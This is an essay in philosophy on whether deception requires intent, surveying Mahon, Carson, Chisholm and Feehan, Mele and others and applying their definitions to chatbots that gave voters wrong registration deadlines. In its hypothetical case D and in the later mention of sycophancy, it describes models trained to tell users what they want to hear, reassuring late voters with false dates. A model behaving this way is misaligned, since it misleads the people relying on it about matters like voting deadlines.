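# Defining deception: whether it requires intent, and why the ethics of AI may use a broader notion

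## Deceiving, misleading and lying

To deceive, on the usual account, is to cause a false belief. Philosophers disagree about whether the deceiver must intend to cause it. The narrow notion of deception requires this intent, while the broad notion also covers false beliefs caused unintentionally. James Mahon treats a version of the narrow notion as the traditional definition in his survey of the field, *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008). The disagreement has become practical with chatbots, which can leave users with false beliefs that nobody wanted them to have. Judith Simon, who works on the ethics of information technology at the University of Hamburg, adopts the broad notion for generative AI in *Generative AI and Four Types of Deception* (blog of the American Philosophical Association, 2025).

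### Lying and deceiving

A person can lie without deceiving and deceive without lying, though everyday speech often treats the two words as synonyms. On the traditional definition, as Mahon states it, someone lies when she makes a statement to another person that she believes to be false, intending that person to believe it. This definition covers only what the speaker does, believes and intends, so the hearer does not have to be convinced. If Sophie tells Nicole, untruthfully, that she got no homework today, Sophie has lied even if Nicole does not believe her.

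On the traditional definition, a lie need not be false. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, the prisoner Pablo Ibbieta tells his Fascist interrogators that his comrade Ramon Gris is hiding in the cemetery, though he thinks Gris is with his cousins. By chance Gris is in the cemetery, and the guards arrest him there. Ibbieta lied, but he did not deceive his interrogators about where Gris was, because what they came to believe was true. A speaker who says that the enemy has weapons of mass destruction, and believes it, is not lying even if the claim is false.

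Philosophers, following Gilbert Ryle, call "deceive" a success verb. Like "win" or "find", it applies only if a certain result comes about, in this case a false belief. Someone who tries to deceive and fails has not deceived anyone. Defenders of the narrow and the broad notion agree on this, so a voter who reads a false deadline on a screen and disbelieves it has not been deceived on either view.

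Lying requires a statement, but people can also deceive through actions or silence. Immanuel Kant gives the example of a man who packs a bag as though he were going on holiday, in order to catch a thief. Mahon adds the unmarried woman who wears a wedding ring and the civilian who wears a police uniform. Silence is a lie only when it stands in for a statement, as in *People v. Meza*, a 1987 California case in which the court treated a prospective juror's silence as the answer "no" and which ended in a perjury conviction.

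People can also deceive with true statements. John asks Mary, whom he is dating, whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. Mary answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but Mary also had a date with Valentino the night before. She has not lied, because she has said nothing that she believes to be false. If John concludes that she has not seen Valentino, as she meant him to, she has deceived him. A truthful statement made in order to deceive is called a palter.

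A separate controversy is whether lying always involves an intention to deceive. Some philosophers argue that a frightened witness who gives false testimony under oath is lying even if he doesn't hope anyone will believe it. Either view of the witness leaves open what counts as deception, because deceiving is a different act from lying and has its own test.

### Causing a false belief without meaning to

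Mahon quotes the 1989 *Oxford English Dictionary*, which defines deceiving as "To cause to believe what is false". This definition mentions only an effect, not the state of mind of whoever produced it, so read literally, it implies that a person who unintentionally causes a false belief has deceived someone. It also implies that a white object that looks red in a certain light deceives the person looking at it. Mahon considers this breadth the definition's main problem.

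Other dictionaries do little to settle whether deceiving requires intent. The American Heritage Dictionary defines *deceive* by its effect alone, "To cause to believe what is not true", and lists "appearances can deceive" among its uses. But a note on synonyms in the same entry says that the word "stresses the deliberate misrepresentation of what one knows to be true". The note describes "mislead" as often but not always intentional, and Merriam-Webster also allows misleading without intent, with a confusing road sign as its example. English usage therefore supports both notions of "deceive", and it clearly permits unintended misleading.

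Unintended deception, which is causing a false belief without intending to, can be inadvertent or mistaken. In Mahon's example of the inadvertent kind, Steffi correctly believes that there is a talk on Friday about the metaphysician David Lewis and the Christians. She tells Paul that there is a talk on "Lewis and the Christians". Paul thinks she means C. S. Lewis, the author of the Narnia books and a well-known defender of Christianity, so he forms a false belief about the talk. In Mahon's example of the mistaken kind, Steffi wrongly believes that there is no philosophy talk on Friday. She tells Paul so, and he believes her.

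In inadvertent deception, the speaker says something she rightly believes, but the hearer takes it in a sense that is false. In mistaken deception, the speaker passes on a falsehood she believes. Steffi could correct Paul about Lewis as soon as she noticed how he had understood her, since she already knows the truth, but somebody would have to correct her about the missing talk before she could correct him. Both cases are deception under the dictionary definition, though she lies in neither.

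Philosophers disagree about whether these cases count as deception. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan, among others, accept that deception can be unintended. Thomas Carson, in *Lying, deception, and related concepts*, defines deception roughly as intentionally causing someone to have false beliefs, which excludes both cases. Those who side with Carson say instead that Steffi "misled" Paul, where misleading someone means causing them to have a false belief, intentionally or not. (Some writers also use "misleading" more narrowly, for deceiving someone with true statements, as Mary does.) In the wider sense, everyone can agree that Steffi misled Paul twice, even if they disagree about whether she also deceived him.

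A person intends a result when she aims at it, either for its own sake or as a means to something else. In a weaker sense, she obliquely intends a result that she foresees and accepts but does not aim at. The term goes back to Bentham's *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), which distinguishes consequences that are directly intentional from those that are intentional "only obliquely". For example, a company that knew its website showed an old deadline, and left it up to save the cost of an update, would obliquely intend the false beliefs that resulted, because it would knowingly accept them without aiming at them.

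The concept of belief also needs refining, because people are often unsure. Credence is how probable a person takes a claim to be, on a scale from 0 to 1. If a deadline falls on 6 October and a wrong answer lowers a reader's credence in that date from 0.9 to 0.4, she may not believe outright in any other date, but the answer has still moved her away from the truth. A definition that mentions only acquiring false beliefs does not obviously cover this case.

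### Five ways to a wrong date

Suppose the deadline for registering to vote by post is 6 October, but a user comes away from a chatbot believing it is 13 October. The user could have formed this belief in several ways. In the cases below, the operator is whoever runs the chatbot, and the model is the program behind it, which has learned from large amounts of text to produce likely continuations.

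- (A) The operator instructed the bot to mislead voters.
- (B) The operator's database is out of date and everyone trusts it.
- (C) The model produced a plausible date with no source.
- (D) Training, the process that adjusts a model's behaviour, rewarded answers that users like, so the model reassures people who are late.
- (E) The bot truthfully gave 13 October as the deadline for online registration, and the user took it to cover postal forms.

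The user holds the same false belief in all five cases. In case A, someone clearly intends to cause it. Case B resembles Steffi's error about the missing talk, and case E resembles the mix-up over Lewis. Cases C and D fit neither pattern well. In C, the user may have been the first to believe the date was 13 October, so there may have been no mistaken speaker who passed the belief on. In D, the people involved need not have wanted voters to have the wrong date, but the reassuring answer is not an accident, because training favoured answers of that sort.

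Chatbots made comparable errors before the American midterm elections of November 2026. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) describes how Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, answered questions about voting in Michigan's 4th congressional district with deadlines for online and postal registration that were later than the real ones. The example accompanied a study by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, which found in its October data that 13.9% of answers on voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate. Anthropic objected that the researchers had done some of their testing through a programming interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The researchers replied that a separate comparison with the ordinary web version gave similar results. AFP's *Spewing US election falsehoods, AI chatbots face scrutiny* reports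 that Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash gave 3 November as the last day to request a postal ballot in Pennsylvania, which was a week too late, the same margin as in the invented example.

A study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue sorts such errors into categories close to cases B, C and E. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) asked six models 15 ordinary voter questions for each of ten states, in English and in Spanish, and checked the answers against references they compiled from official sources. They coded 6% of the English answers as outdated. For example, five of the six models gave Arizona's old deadline for fixing a problem with a ballot signature, which was five business days after the election instead of five calendar days. Another 6% were inaccurate in other ways, including invented deadlines. A further 16% were incomplete or unclear, meaning that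 the core of the answer was right but a voter who followed it could still miss a deadline or lose her vote.

These percentages are not an estimate for the whole country, because the researchers chose several of the states for their recent rule changes and put each question to each model only once per language. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) reports much better results for ChatGPT and Google's AI search. It found no factual errors in 402 answers from January and February 2026, although many answers left out information that voters needed. Some of the Google answers had by then become just lists of links, which offer few chances for errors such as a wrong date.

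The reporting offers only partial parallels to cases A and D. AFP describes how Google's AI Overview repeated an unfounded allegation against a Senate candidate in Texas that showed signs of a Russian disinformation campaign. If it did come from such a campaign, an outsider intended voters to believe a falsehood, whereas in A the operator has that intent. For D, de la Fuente and colleagues tested single questions with no earlier conversation, and they warn that longer exchanges could introduce sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear.

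A coder who sees only the answer cannot tell most of these cases apart. "13 October" looks the same whether it came from an instruction, a stale database or no source at all. De la Fuente and colleagues had to infer the causes of error from patterns across models. All six models did rather poorly in Arizona, which suggested to the researchers that current information was hard to find. In Ohio, accuracy ranged from 30% to 83%, and they attributed the spread to differences in the models' ability.

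## The definition that requires intent

According to the definition that Mahon presents as traditional in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry (D1), to deceive someone is to intentionally cause her to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. Mahon does not accept D1 as it stands and defends another definition, D4, which goes back to his earlier article *A Definition of Deceiving* (Mahon 2007). In that article he rejected six older definitions, including the dictionary's and that of Chisholm and Feehan, in favour of a modified version of one by Gary Fuller. D1 to D4 all require intent, but they differ over what the deceiver must believe and how the false belief must come about.

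### The parts of D1

D1 applies when four conditions hold: the deceiver causes someone to have a belief, the belief is false, the deceiver knows or believes that it is false, and she causes it intentionally.

A deceiver can cause the false belief in almost any way. Suppose Mickey and Danny believe that the FBI is listening to their phone call, and Mickey says "The pick-up is at midnight tomorrow" so that the agents will believe it. On the traditional definition of lying, Mickey does not lie to the agents, because he is talking to Danny, but he deceives them if they believe him. Someone can even deceive a distrustful listener by telling the truth. Pavel, who is going to Pinsk, says so to Trofim, expecting Trofim to think he is lying and conclude that Pavel is going to Minsk. In both cases the relevant intention concerns what somebody will believe. D1 also does not require the victim to be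 a person, so one can deceive a dog or an infant, provided it has beliefs.

The belief must be false, which is why Ibbieta, in Sartre's story, did not deceive his interrogators about where Gris was. *Lying, Liars and Language* (Simpson 1992) describes a looser standard, on which the victim has to be in error only from the deceiver's point of view. By this standard, someone who thinks the earth is round and persuades a friend that it is flat has succeeded, whatever the earth's actual shape, and so did Ibbieta. Under D1, his attempt failed, which seems the better description, since the guards found Gris where Ibbieta had sent them.

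Intention and the deceiver's own belief are separate requirements that exclude different cases. In the 2008 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Mahon adds them to the dictionary definition one at a time. Adding "intentionally" excludes Steffi's remark about Lewis, since she did not mean Paul to think of C. S. Lewis. It does not exclude her mistake about the philosophy talk. She intended Paul to believe that there was no talk, and this belief was false, so in one sense she intentionally caused a false belief. The definition excludes her mistake only when it also requires the deceiver to believe that the belief is false.

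The phrase "intentionally cause a false belief" is therefore ambiguous. Let *p* be the claim that the victim comes to believe. On a weak reading, the speaker intends the victim to believe *p*, and *p* is false. On a strong reading, the speaker also intends the belief to be false. The weak reading counts honest mistakes as deception, while the strong reading leaves out ordinary swindlers, who seldom care about falsehood for its own sake. A dealer who says that a damaged car has never been in an accident wants the customer to pay more, and he would be just as happy if the claim were true. D1 falls between the two readings. Under D1, the dealer must intend the customer to believe *p* and must himself believe that *p* is false, but he need not intend the customer's belief to be false.

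### From D1 to D4

D2, from Carson's book *Lying and Deception* (2010), requires only that the deceiver intentionally causes a false belief and does not believe it to be true. D1 is stricter, because the deceiver must believe it to be false. Bas van Fraassen gives the example of Michael, who has no opinion about the condition of a bridge but convinces Gertrude that it is safe when it is dangerous. Michael seems to have deceived her, but D1 does not cover the case because he does not believe that what he told her is false.

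Annette Barnes gives a more elaborate example. A shy rabbit lives in Evelyn's garden, and Alyce puts a fake one there to make sure Evelyn will think she is seeing a rabbit, whether or not the real one appears. Evelyn sees the fake and phones Alyce to say that she is looking at a rabbit. Alyce cannot tell which one Evelyn has seen, so she does not know that Evelyn's belief is false.

Mahon finds neither example compelling. In the 2008 version of the entry, he replies that Michael may only have misled Gertrude about the bridge, while deceiving her about his own beliefs. This is plausible if Michael spoke as though he knew. His reply about Alyce seems to be that she lacks the knowledge that her trick has worked, rather than the belief that Evelyn is mistaken. This is harder to accept, because if Alyce knew that Evelyn was mistaken, she would also know that the trick had worked.

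Under D3, a person can deceive someone by causing her to persist in a false belief as well as by causing her to acquire one. This addresses what Mahon calls the most common objection to D1, that a deceiver need not produce a new false belief. Suppose a voter already thinks that the deadline is 13 October and is about to check the county's website. A campaign worker who knows the real date tells her not to bother, because 13 October is right. She believed the falsehood before he spoke, but she would have given it up if he had not spoken. Chisholm and Feehan use this "but for the act" test for such cases.

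D3 also restores D1's requirement that the deceiver know or believe that the belief is false. Each revision answers a separate objection to D1 and does not always keep the previous change. Michael deceives Gertrude about the bridge under D2, but not under D3 or D4.

D4 requires the deceiver to bring about evidence on which the victim bases the false belief. D1, D2 and D3 don't require this, so under them Andrew deceives Ben if he knows that there are no vampires in England but makes Ben believe that there are by operating on his brain, drugging him or giving him an electric shock. Linsky, Fuller and Barnes, among others, object that a deceiver has to work through evidence. Andrew would do so if he convinced Ben with a book that claims to prove that there are vampires in England. D4 also fits a condition that Mahon sets in the 2007 article, that deceiving must involve the agency of the deceived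 person. Ben considers the book and draws a conclusion from it, whereas an operation on his brain bypasses his judgement.

Another case in Fuller's version of the story is less convincing. Andrew gets Ben to read someone else's book, and Ben comes to believe in vampires. Under D4, Andrew has not deceived Ben, because he did not produce the evidence. But passing on another person's forgery is a familiar way to deceive people. A defender of D4 could reply that recommending the book is itself evidence, which Andrew did produce, but then D4 would hardly exclude the case.

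Mahon has since become less sure about the brain operation. Carson allows for a definition on which any way of causing a false belief counts, including hypnosis and stimulation of the cortex. In *Lying and Deception*, his review of Carson's book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Mahon wrote that operating on a sleeping person so that he wakes up with a false belief "should at least be up for consideration" as deception.

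Other philosophers treat the same question as one about how deception differs from manipulation. Cohen (2018), in *Manipulation and Deception*, holds that some ways of intentionally causing a false belief are manipulation but not deception, and he defines deception in terms of communication. Fallis (2024), in *Deceiving versus manipulating*, proposes a definition based on evidence. This dispute does not affect the intent requirement, since Andrew intends Ben to believe a falsehood whether he operates on him or writes him a book.

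### Ignorance and error

Chisholm and Feehan also count some ways of keeping people from the truth as deception, which they call negative deception. An example is hiding a section of the newspaper from someone so that she will not learn about an earthquake abroad. Mahon objects that she ends up with no false belief. Not knowing the capital of Estonia is different from thinking it is Riga. He says the same about the film *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, in which a company erases its clients' memories of past relationships. In his view, this makes the clients ignorant but does not deceive them. Carson likewise lists preventing people from acquiring true beliefs as a concept separate from deception.

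Withholding information and deceiving are harder to separate in practice, because people draw conclusions from what others leave out. In an example from Carson's book, a tax adviser knows of an exemption that would save her client a lot of money but does not mention it. The client expects her to mention such things, so he wrongly concludes that he cannot save any more. Carson counts this as deception. In Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Mahon agrees that it would be deception if the adviser intentionally caused the false belief, but he doubts that the client's expectation is enough to show that she did, since she might just have been lazy.

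The voter whose credence in 6 October falls from 0.9 to 0.4 raises a related problem. If she ends up with no view about the date, D4 does not apply to the person who lowered her confidence, even if he did it on purpose. On Mahon's view, making her less sure of a truth brings her closer to ignorance than to error.

### The arguments for requiring intent

Mahon lists Linsky, van Horne, Barnes, Carson, Saul and Faulkner among the philosophers who hold that nobody can deceive inadvertently or by mistake. Some arguments for this position are stronger than others.

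One objection to the dictionary definition is that, without a requirement of intent, even mere appearances deceive, such as a white object that looks red, an example for which Mahon cites Faulkner. A defender of the definition could answer that people do say that appearances deceive. Simpson suggests, without developing the idea, that such talk may be a faded metaphor, in which speakers describe the senses as if they were agents with intentions. He may well be right, but this does little to show that deception requires intent. A definition could also exclude the white object by requiring that a person do the deceiving, and D7, Chisholm and Feehan's own definition, appears to exclude it. A definition that required only a person would still cover Steffi, because she is a person and caused both of Paul's false beliefs.

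Accidents are a more serious problem for the broad notion. Speakers cannot foresee every way others might misunderstand them. If every misunderstanding were deception, a lecturer would deceive some of her students almost every time she taught. Requiring intent solves this problem, because a person who means to produce a false belief does not produce it by accident. But it may not be the only solution. The philosopher Vladimir Krstić, in *A Functional Analysis of Human Deception* (2024), excludes accidents by requiring that the behaviour's function be to mislead, whatever the person intended.

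Honest errors need separate treatment because they are only partly accidental. Steffi told Paul there was no philosophy talk so that he would believe it, and it was no accident that he did. Only the falsity of his belief was accidental. Steffi differs from a liar because she believed it too. So if a definition should exclude honest errors, that is a reason for D1's condition about what the deceiver believes, since the condition about intention does not exclude them.

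"Deceive" also implies wrongdoing. Telling Paul that Steffi deceived him would normally suggest that she had done something underhand, and she could fairly protest that she had not. Carson defends his definition on similar moral grounds. As quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he grants that no definition of deception can match everyone's linguistic intuitions in every case, but he takes deception's "morally salient feature" to be that someone intentionally causes a false belief without believing it to be true.

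This is a good reason to prefer the narrow notion when deciding whom to blame, but a weaker reason to think that deception as such requires intent. D1 contains no moral condition, so it already covers deceivers who may have done nothing wrong, such as the man in Kant's example who packs a bag to catch a thief. If the accusation is only a presumption of fault, something less than intent could justify it. Someone who repeats a rumour about a voting deadline without checking it has not tried to make anyone believe a falsehood, but a voter who misses the deadline because of it can reasonably fault her.

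Carson's ethics also gives some support to a definition that does not require intent. He holds a moral presumption against harmful deception, and he explains the harm by saying that people cannot pursue their ends effectively when they act on false beliefs. This is equally true of false beliefs that nobody intended.

The last argument for requiring intent is that, in Carson's usage, "mislead" already covers the unintended cases. In that usage, Steffi misled Paul but did not deceive him, while a swindler both misleads and deceives his victims. If "deceive" were as broad as "mislead", the two verbs would mean the same thing, and speakers would need another word for the intentional cases.

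The drawback is that "misleading" also has a narrower sense, which Leth (2022) contrasts with lying in *Lying and Misleading in Context*, and in that sense Mary misled John on purpose. A writer who prefers the broad notion can also add an adjective to mark intentional cases, as Simpson does with "intentional deception". The narrow usage is therefore convenient, but the vocabulary argument doesn't show that the broad one is mistaken.

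### When the speaker only foresees the false belief

How much D1 excludes depends on whether "intentionally" includes oblique intention. *Intention, Foresight and Responsibility*, a chapter on intention in the law, starts from a central sense of intending. In this sense, a person who expects and wants an effect still doesn't intend it unless she acts in order to bring it about.

Krstić tests whether oblique intention is enough for deception with a scene from the film *Yes Man* (2008). Carl is playing a game in which he has to say yes to everything. Alison, who doesn't know about the game, asks him to move in with her, and he says yes. He knows his answer will give her a false belief about what he wants, but he says yes to follow the rules, and her believing him doesn't help him do that.

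Krstić concludes that Carl intentionally deceives Alison, though his intention is oblique. Krstić (2023) argues more generally in *Lying* that many lies philosophers had thought free of any intention to deceive do involve intentional deception, sometimes of this oblique sort. The same reasoning could apply to Carson's frightened witness, who lies to save his life. Carson calls the jury's false belief an unintended "side effect". Sneddon (2024) replies in *Lying and oblique intention* that Krstić is wrong about the cases and about the notion of oblique intention itself.

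One way to tell whether Carl aims at the false belief is to ask whether he would have failed if Alison had seen through him. He would still have kept to the rules, and nothing he was trying to do would have gone wrong, whereas a swindler fails if his victim sees through him. So Carl does not intend the false belief in the central sense, and on a strict reading of D1 he has only misled Alison.

This puts Carl in the same category as Steffi, which seems wrong. Steffi did not know that Paul would think of the wrong Lewis, whereas Carl knew what Alison would believe, knew it was false, and could have told her about the game. It seems better to let oblique intention count, at least where the speaker foresees a particular false belief in a particular person.

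Without that restriction, the narrow notion would become very broad. A company whose chatbot answers millions of questions about voting knows that some answers will be wrong and that some users will believe them. It accepts this as a consequence of running the service, so in a loose sense it obliquely intends the false beliefs. Under D1, it still does not deceive a user who comes away believing the date is 13 October, because it does not believe that this particular answer is false.

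D2 is less able to rule out this result. It requires only that the company not believe the answer is true, and a company that has never considered the answer meets that condition. If D2 is combined with a loose notion of oblique intention, many chatbot operators may therefore count as deceiving their users, even though the definition nominally requires intent.

### Verdicts on the five cases

Of the five cases in which a user might come to believe that the deadline is 13 October, only case A is clearly deception under D1. These judgments are about the people behind the chatbot, because whether the model could have intentions of its own is a separate question.

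In case A, the operator intends voters to believe something he knows is false. They believe it on the evidence of the chatbot's answer, so D4 also applies. It makes no difference if the operator let the model choose the wrong date, because he would still believe that any date voters took from it was false.

In case B, the operator himself believes the date in the database, so D1 does not apply. The verdict may change if someone at the company discovers that the database is out of date and leaves it running to save money. She then obliquely intends the users' false belief. She deceives them if oblique intention is enough and leaving the database running counts as causing the belief rather than merely allowing it.

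D1 does not apply in case E either, because nobody intended postal voters to misread the true statement about online registration. If the operator had chosen the wording to make them misread it, the answer would have been a palter like Mary's, and D1 would have applied.

Case C is closest to the bridge example, since nobody had any view about the date before the model produced it. But Michael set out to convince Gertrude that the bridge was safe, and nobody at the company was trying to make anyone believe that the deadline was 13 October. D1 therefore does not apply, and D2 applies only if very loose foresight counts as intention. If the operator knows that the model makes up dates but advertises it as reliable anyway, Mahon's reply about Michael suggests it is more accurate to say that the operator has deceived users about how far they can trust the chatbot, and has misled them about the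 deadline.

In case D, requiring intent and excluding accidents lead to different verdicts. If the developers wanted only to satisfy users, none of definitions D1 to D4 applies. Yet the reassuring answer a late voter gets is not an accident. The developers would come closer to deceiving her if they had foreseen this effect and gone ahead, but the verdict would still depend on whether such general foresight is enough. Someone who requires intent only to exclude accidents would need another reason to exclude this case.

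## The dictionary definition and the case for unintended deception

Some philosophers reject the intent requirement. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mahon lists Demos, Fuller, Chisholm and Feehan, Adler and Gert, in works from 1960 to 2005, as holding that people can deceive inadvertently or by mistake. Mele argues explicitly for the same position in *Real self-deception* (1997).

Fuller is also one of the philosophers who hold that a deceiver must work through evidence, as D4 requires. That requirement is separate from the requirement that the deceiver intend the result. Both times that Steffi misinformed Paul, he based his belief on what she had told him, although she did not mean to deceive him.

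### Chisholm and Feehan's scheme

Chisholm and Feehan classify deception by two distinctions. Deception is positive if the victim acquires or keeps a false belief, and negative if the victim loses or never gets a true one. Either kind is deception by commission if the deceiver causes the result, and by omission if she only allows it.

Mahon reaches their definition in three steps. D5 adds the negative forms to the positive ones, D6 adds omissions, and D7 removes the word "intentionally". Under D7, someone deceives another person if she causes or allows that person to acquire a false belief, to continue in one, to lose a true belief or to go without one. D5 also drops D1's condition about what the deceiver believes, so on the weak reading of "intentionally" it covers Steffi's mistake about the philosophy talk even though it still contains the word.

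Mahon's examples of omission involve people who know the truth. One person knows that a company forced out its chief executive for mismanaging funds, but lets someone else read that he resigned for health reasons. A parent does not correct a child's belief in Santa Claus. D7 does not require the person to know the truth. The invented cases below involve a clerk who has no wish to mislead anyone. She works at an election office where the deadline for postal registration is 6 October.

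| Effect on the voter | The clerk causes it | The clerk allows it |
|---|---|---|
| Acquires a false belief | She misreads her calendar and tells him 13 October. | She does not notice him copying 13 October from an old poster. |
| Continues in a false belief | He is starting to doubt that the date is 13 October, and she wrongly assures him that it is. | He mentions 13 October while she is thinking about something else, and she does not correct him. |
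| Loses a true belief | She chats to him about parking, and he forgets the date. | She does not notice that a noisy printer is distracting him, and he forgets the date. |
| Never gets a true belief | She moves a plant, which now hides the notice with the date. | She forgets to put up the notice. |

All eight are deception under D7. Telling the voter a wrong date resembles Steffi's mistake, and people can reasonably disagree about whether it is deception. It is much harder to believe that the clerk deceives anyone by moving a plant. Chisholm and Feehan admit that Augustine and Aquinas did not call hiding the truth deception. However, *In the Mind's Eye* (1991), a National Academies report on human performance, counts hiding and withholding information as deception. It holds that the types of deception have at best a family resemblance, Wittgenstein's term for overlapping similarities among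 things that do not all share one feature.

Removing the intent requirement creates a bigger problem for deception by omission than for deception by commission. Few people keep quiet so that a given voter will be wrong, so requiring intent limits who can deceive him by omission. Without that requirement, D7 gives no way to tell which of the thousands of people who didn't tell him the date allowed his error. Perhaps only those who noticed the error, or whose job was to prevent it, count as allowing it, but that would be a further condition.

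A philosopher who drops intent need not accept the rest of the scheme. She could keep only positive deception by commission, which means causing another person to acquire or keep a false belief. This is close to the dictionary definition, and it covers both of Steffi's errors but not the plant. Sakama and Caminada (2010), in *The Many Faces of Deception*, show more formally that the parts can be separated. They translate Chisholm and Feehan's forms into a logic of action and belief, define commission and omission separately, and study intended deception as a further topic.

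The negative forms do have the advantage of covering the voter whose credence that the deadline is 6 October falls from 0.9 to 0.4. She has lost a true belief. Whether she has also acquired a false one depends on how much credence a belief requires. Mele suggests that readers who think in degrees can take "believes" to mean a credence above 0.5. Her credence that the deadline is some other day should now be 0.6, so by Mele's rule she falsely believes that it is not 6 October. Only a credence of exactly 0.5 would have left her with no belief either way. If belief required a credence above 0.8, she would have no belief either way at any credence from 0.2 to 0.8. Mahon's distinction between ignorance and error, on which he bases his objection to negative deception, therefore depends partly on the threshold chosen.

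### Mele's argument and Krstić's reply

Mele argues against two claims that other writers had treated as true by definition. One is that a person deceives someone into believing something only if she knows or truly believes that it is false. The other is that deceiving is always intentional. He accepts both as descriptions of stereotypical deception between two people, but denies that they hold by definition. His argument has five steps:

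1. In a standard use, "deceived" means "mistaken", as in "Unless I am deceived, I left my keys in my car."
2. The active verb has a corresponding use, in which to deceive is "to cause to believe what is false". Mele cites the *Oxford English Dictionary* for this.
3. People can cause false beliefs without intending to, and without disbelieving what they pass on.
4. Mele did so himself. He wrongly believed that his son's keys were on his desk and told him so, and his son believed him.
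5. So Mele deceived his son, "in the sense identified", though he did it unintentionally and believed what he said.

Krstić objects that the conclusion does not follow. He grants that "deceived" can mean "mistaken" and that people can cause false beliefs unintentionally. But he thinks Mele also needs a hidden premise that "deceiving" and "causing to believe what is false" have the same meaning and reference. Krstić rejects this premise because misjudging, misperceiving and miscalculating also cause people to believe what is false but are not forms of deceiving.

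However, step 2 does state the premise, as a claim about one sense of the word. The phrase "in the sense identified" then limits the conclusion to that sense. The argument is valid if that sense exists, so Krstić's objection is better understood as a challenge to step 2.

His counterexamples have some force against the dictionary definition. A diner who adds up her bill wrongly causes herself to believe a falsehood, but nobody would say that she had deceived herself. A defender of the definition could answer that the deceiver and the deceived must be different people. Chisholm and Feehan can give this answer, since D7 contains the words "another person". Mele can't easily give it, because he wants a sense of "deceive" that also fits self-deception. If instead the waiter adds up the bill wrongly and tells the diner the total, he is in the same position as Mele with the keys, so insisting that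 he doesn't deceive her assumes the point in dispute.

Step 1 also gives step 2 less support than it appears to. Someone can be "mistaken" without anybody having mistaken him, so a passive form can describe a person's state without a matching active verb. "Unless I am deceived" may be an idiom of this kind. If so, the case for an active sense without intent rests almost entirely on the dictionary. A defender can supply Krstić's missing premise as a claim about one recorded sense of "deceive", but she would need other evidence to show that this sense is the main one, or the one that matters for ethics.

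### What a dictionary can settle

The dictionaries do record that sense, although American Heritage's note on synonyms mentions deliberateness. Related words vary in how strongly they suggest intent. English speakers readily call a calm sea or a gentle-looking slope "deceptive", though neither has intentions, while "deceitful" nearly always implies dishonesty. "Deception" is more ambiguous, since it can mean a trick or simply the state of being mistaken. "Deceptive" is therefore the easiest of these words to apply to a chatbot's answer without implying intent, but calling an answer deceptive does not show that anyone has deceived the user.

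Dictionary definitions are also too brief to settle hard cases. The *Oxford English Dictionary* defines lying as making "a false statement with the intention to deceive". Mahon rejects this definition because it requires the statement to be false, and Ibbieta's lie about the cemetery was true. A philosopher who accepts his criticism can hardly treat the same dictionary as decisive about "deceive". The phrase "intention to deceive" does not imply that deceiving can be unintended, even though the word "intention" might otherwise seem redundant. People also speak of an intention to murder, and there is no unintended murder in the ordinary sense.

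Mele does not treat the dictionary as decisive either. He distinguishes a lexical approach, which starts from a definition of "deceive", from approaches that start from examples or from common-sense theories. Because the dictionary contains weaker and stronger senses, someone taking the lexical approach still has to choose one, and Mele doubts they can do that without looking at examples or theories. He compares the question with whether addiction is a disease. Even if most people thought addictions were diseases by definition, researchers could discover they were not, and addiction would still exist.

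Mele wants to show only that the meaning of the word does not rule out unintended deception, and one established sense without intent is enough for that. The dictionary cannot show which sense is more useful, however. Cohen describes a man who manipulates a woman emotionally so that she will like him. She forms false beliefs as a result, but he did not intend this. On the narrow notion he manipulates her without deceiving her, whereas on the dictionary definition he does both. Someone who uses the narrow notion can still call what he did wrong "manipulation", which may describe it better than "deception" would.

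### How ordinary speakers use the word

No one seems to have published an experiment in which ordinary speakers judge whether someone like Steffi deceived anyone. Claims about what "we" would say of her therefore rest mainly on philosophers' judgments and on dictionaries.

The closest evidence concerns self-deception. *Self-Deception* (Isern-Mas and Hannikainen, 2024) tested which features people without philosophical training look for when they apply that term. In the first two experiments, participants treated features such as intent, a change of belief and a motive as sufficient but not necessary for self-deception. This could be either because different people hold competing theories, one requiring intent and another not, or because each person gives some weight to every feature and hesitates over cases that have only some of them.

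To separate these explanations, Isern-Mas and Hannikainen had the same participants judge several cases. They conclude that the lay concept may mainly have a prototype structure, meaning people judge a case by how closely it resembles a typical example. They know of only one earlier experiment on the lay concept, which Mele published in 2010.

If people apply "deceive" to others in the same way, Steffi's errors are borderline cases, and neither D1 nor the dictionary definition describes ordinary usage correctly, because each states conditions that every case must meet. But this extrapolates from self-deception, and a participant who accepts self-deception without intent may still require intent when one person deceives another. Experiments on lying do not settle the question, since the traditional definition of lying includes an intention to deceive. For example, Kneer (2021), in *Can a Robot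 Lie?*, studied whether people apply the concept of lying to robots, which does not show whether they think a sincere speaker can deceive.

According to the National Academies report, deception by commission is more likely to have moral significance in folk theories than deception by omission. People may therefore call an omission deceptive and still judge it less harshly. An experiment on Steffi's case would have to ask separately whether she deceived Paul and whether she did anything wrong. Otherwise, participants might say she did not deceive him just because they did not want to accuse her.

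### Self-deception

Self-deception gives some authors a further reason to define deception without intent. Suppose a man deceives himself about his wife's affair, and that this has the same structure as deceiving someone else under D1. He must then believe that she is having an affair and also believe that she is not. Mele calls this the static puzzle because it concerns the man's state of mind at a single time. There is also a dynamic puzzle about how he could get into that state. If he intends to deceive himself, he presumably knows what he is doing, and it is hard to see how a trick could work on someone who knows about it. Some authors have concluded that self-deception is impossible.

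Mele concludes instead that self-deception doesn't usually resemble intentional deception of others. He proposes four conditions that are jointly sufficient for it:

- The person's belief is false.
- She treats the relevant evidence in a way that her motives bias.
- This biased treatment causes the belief in a normal way, without a strange chain of coincidences.
- The evidence she has supports the opposite belief better.

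Someone can meet these conditions without intending to deceive herself and without ever having believed the truth.

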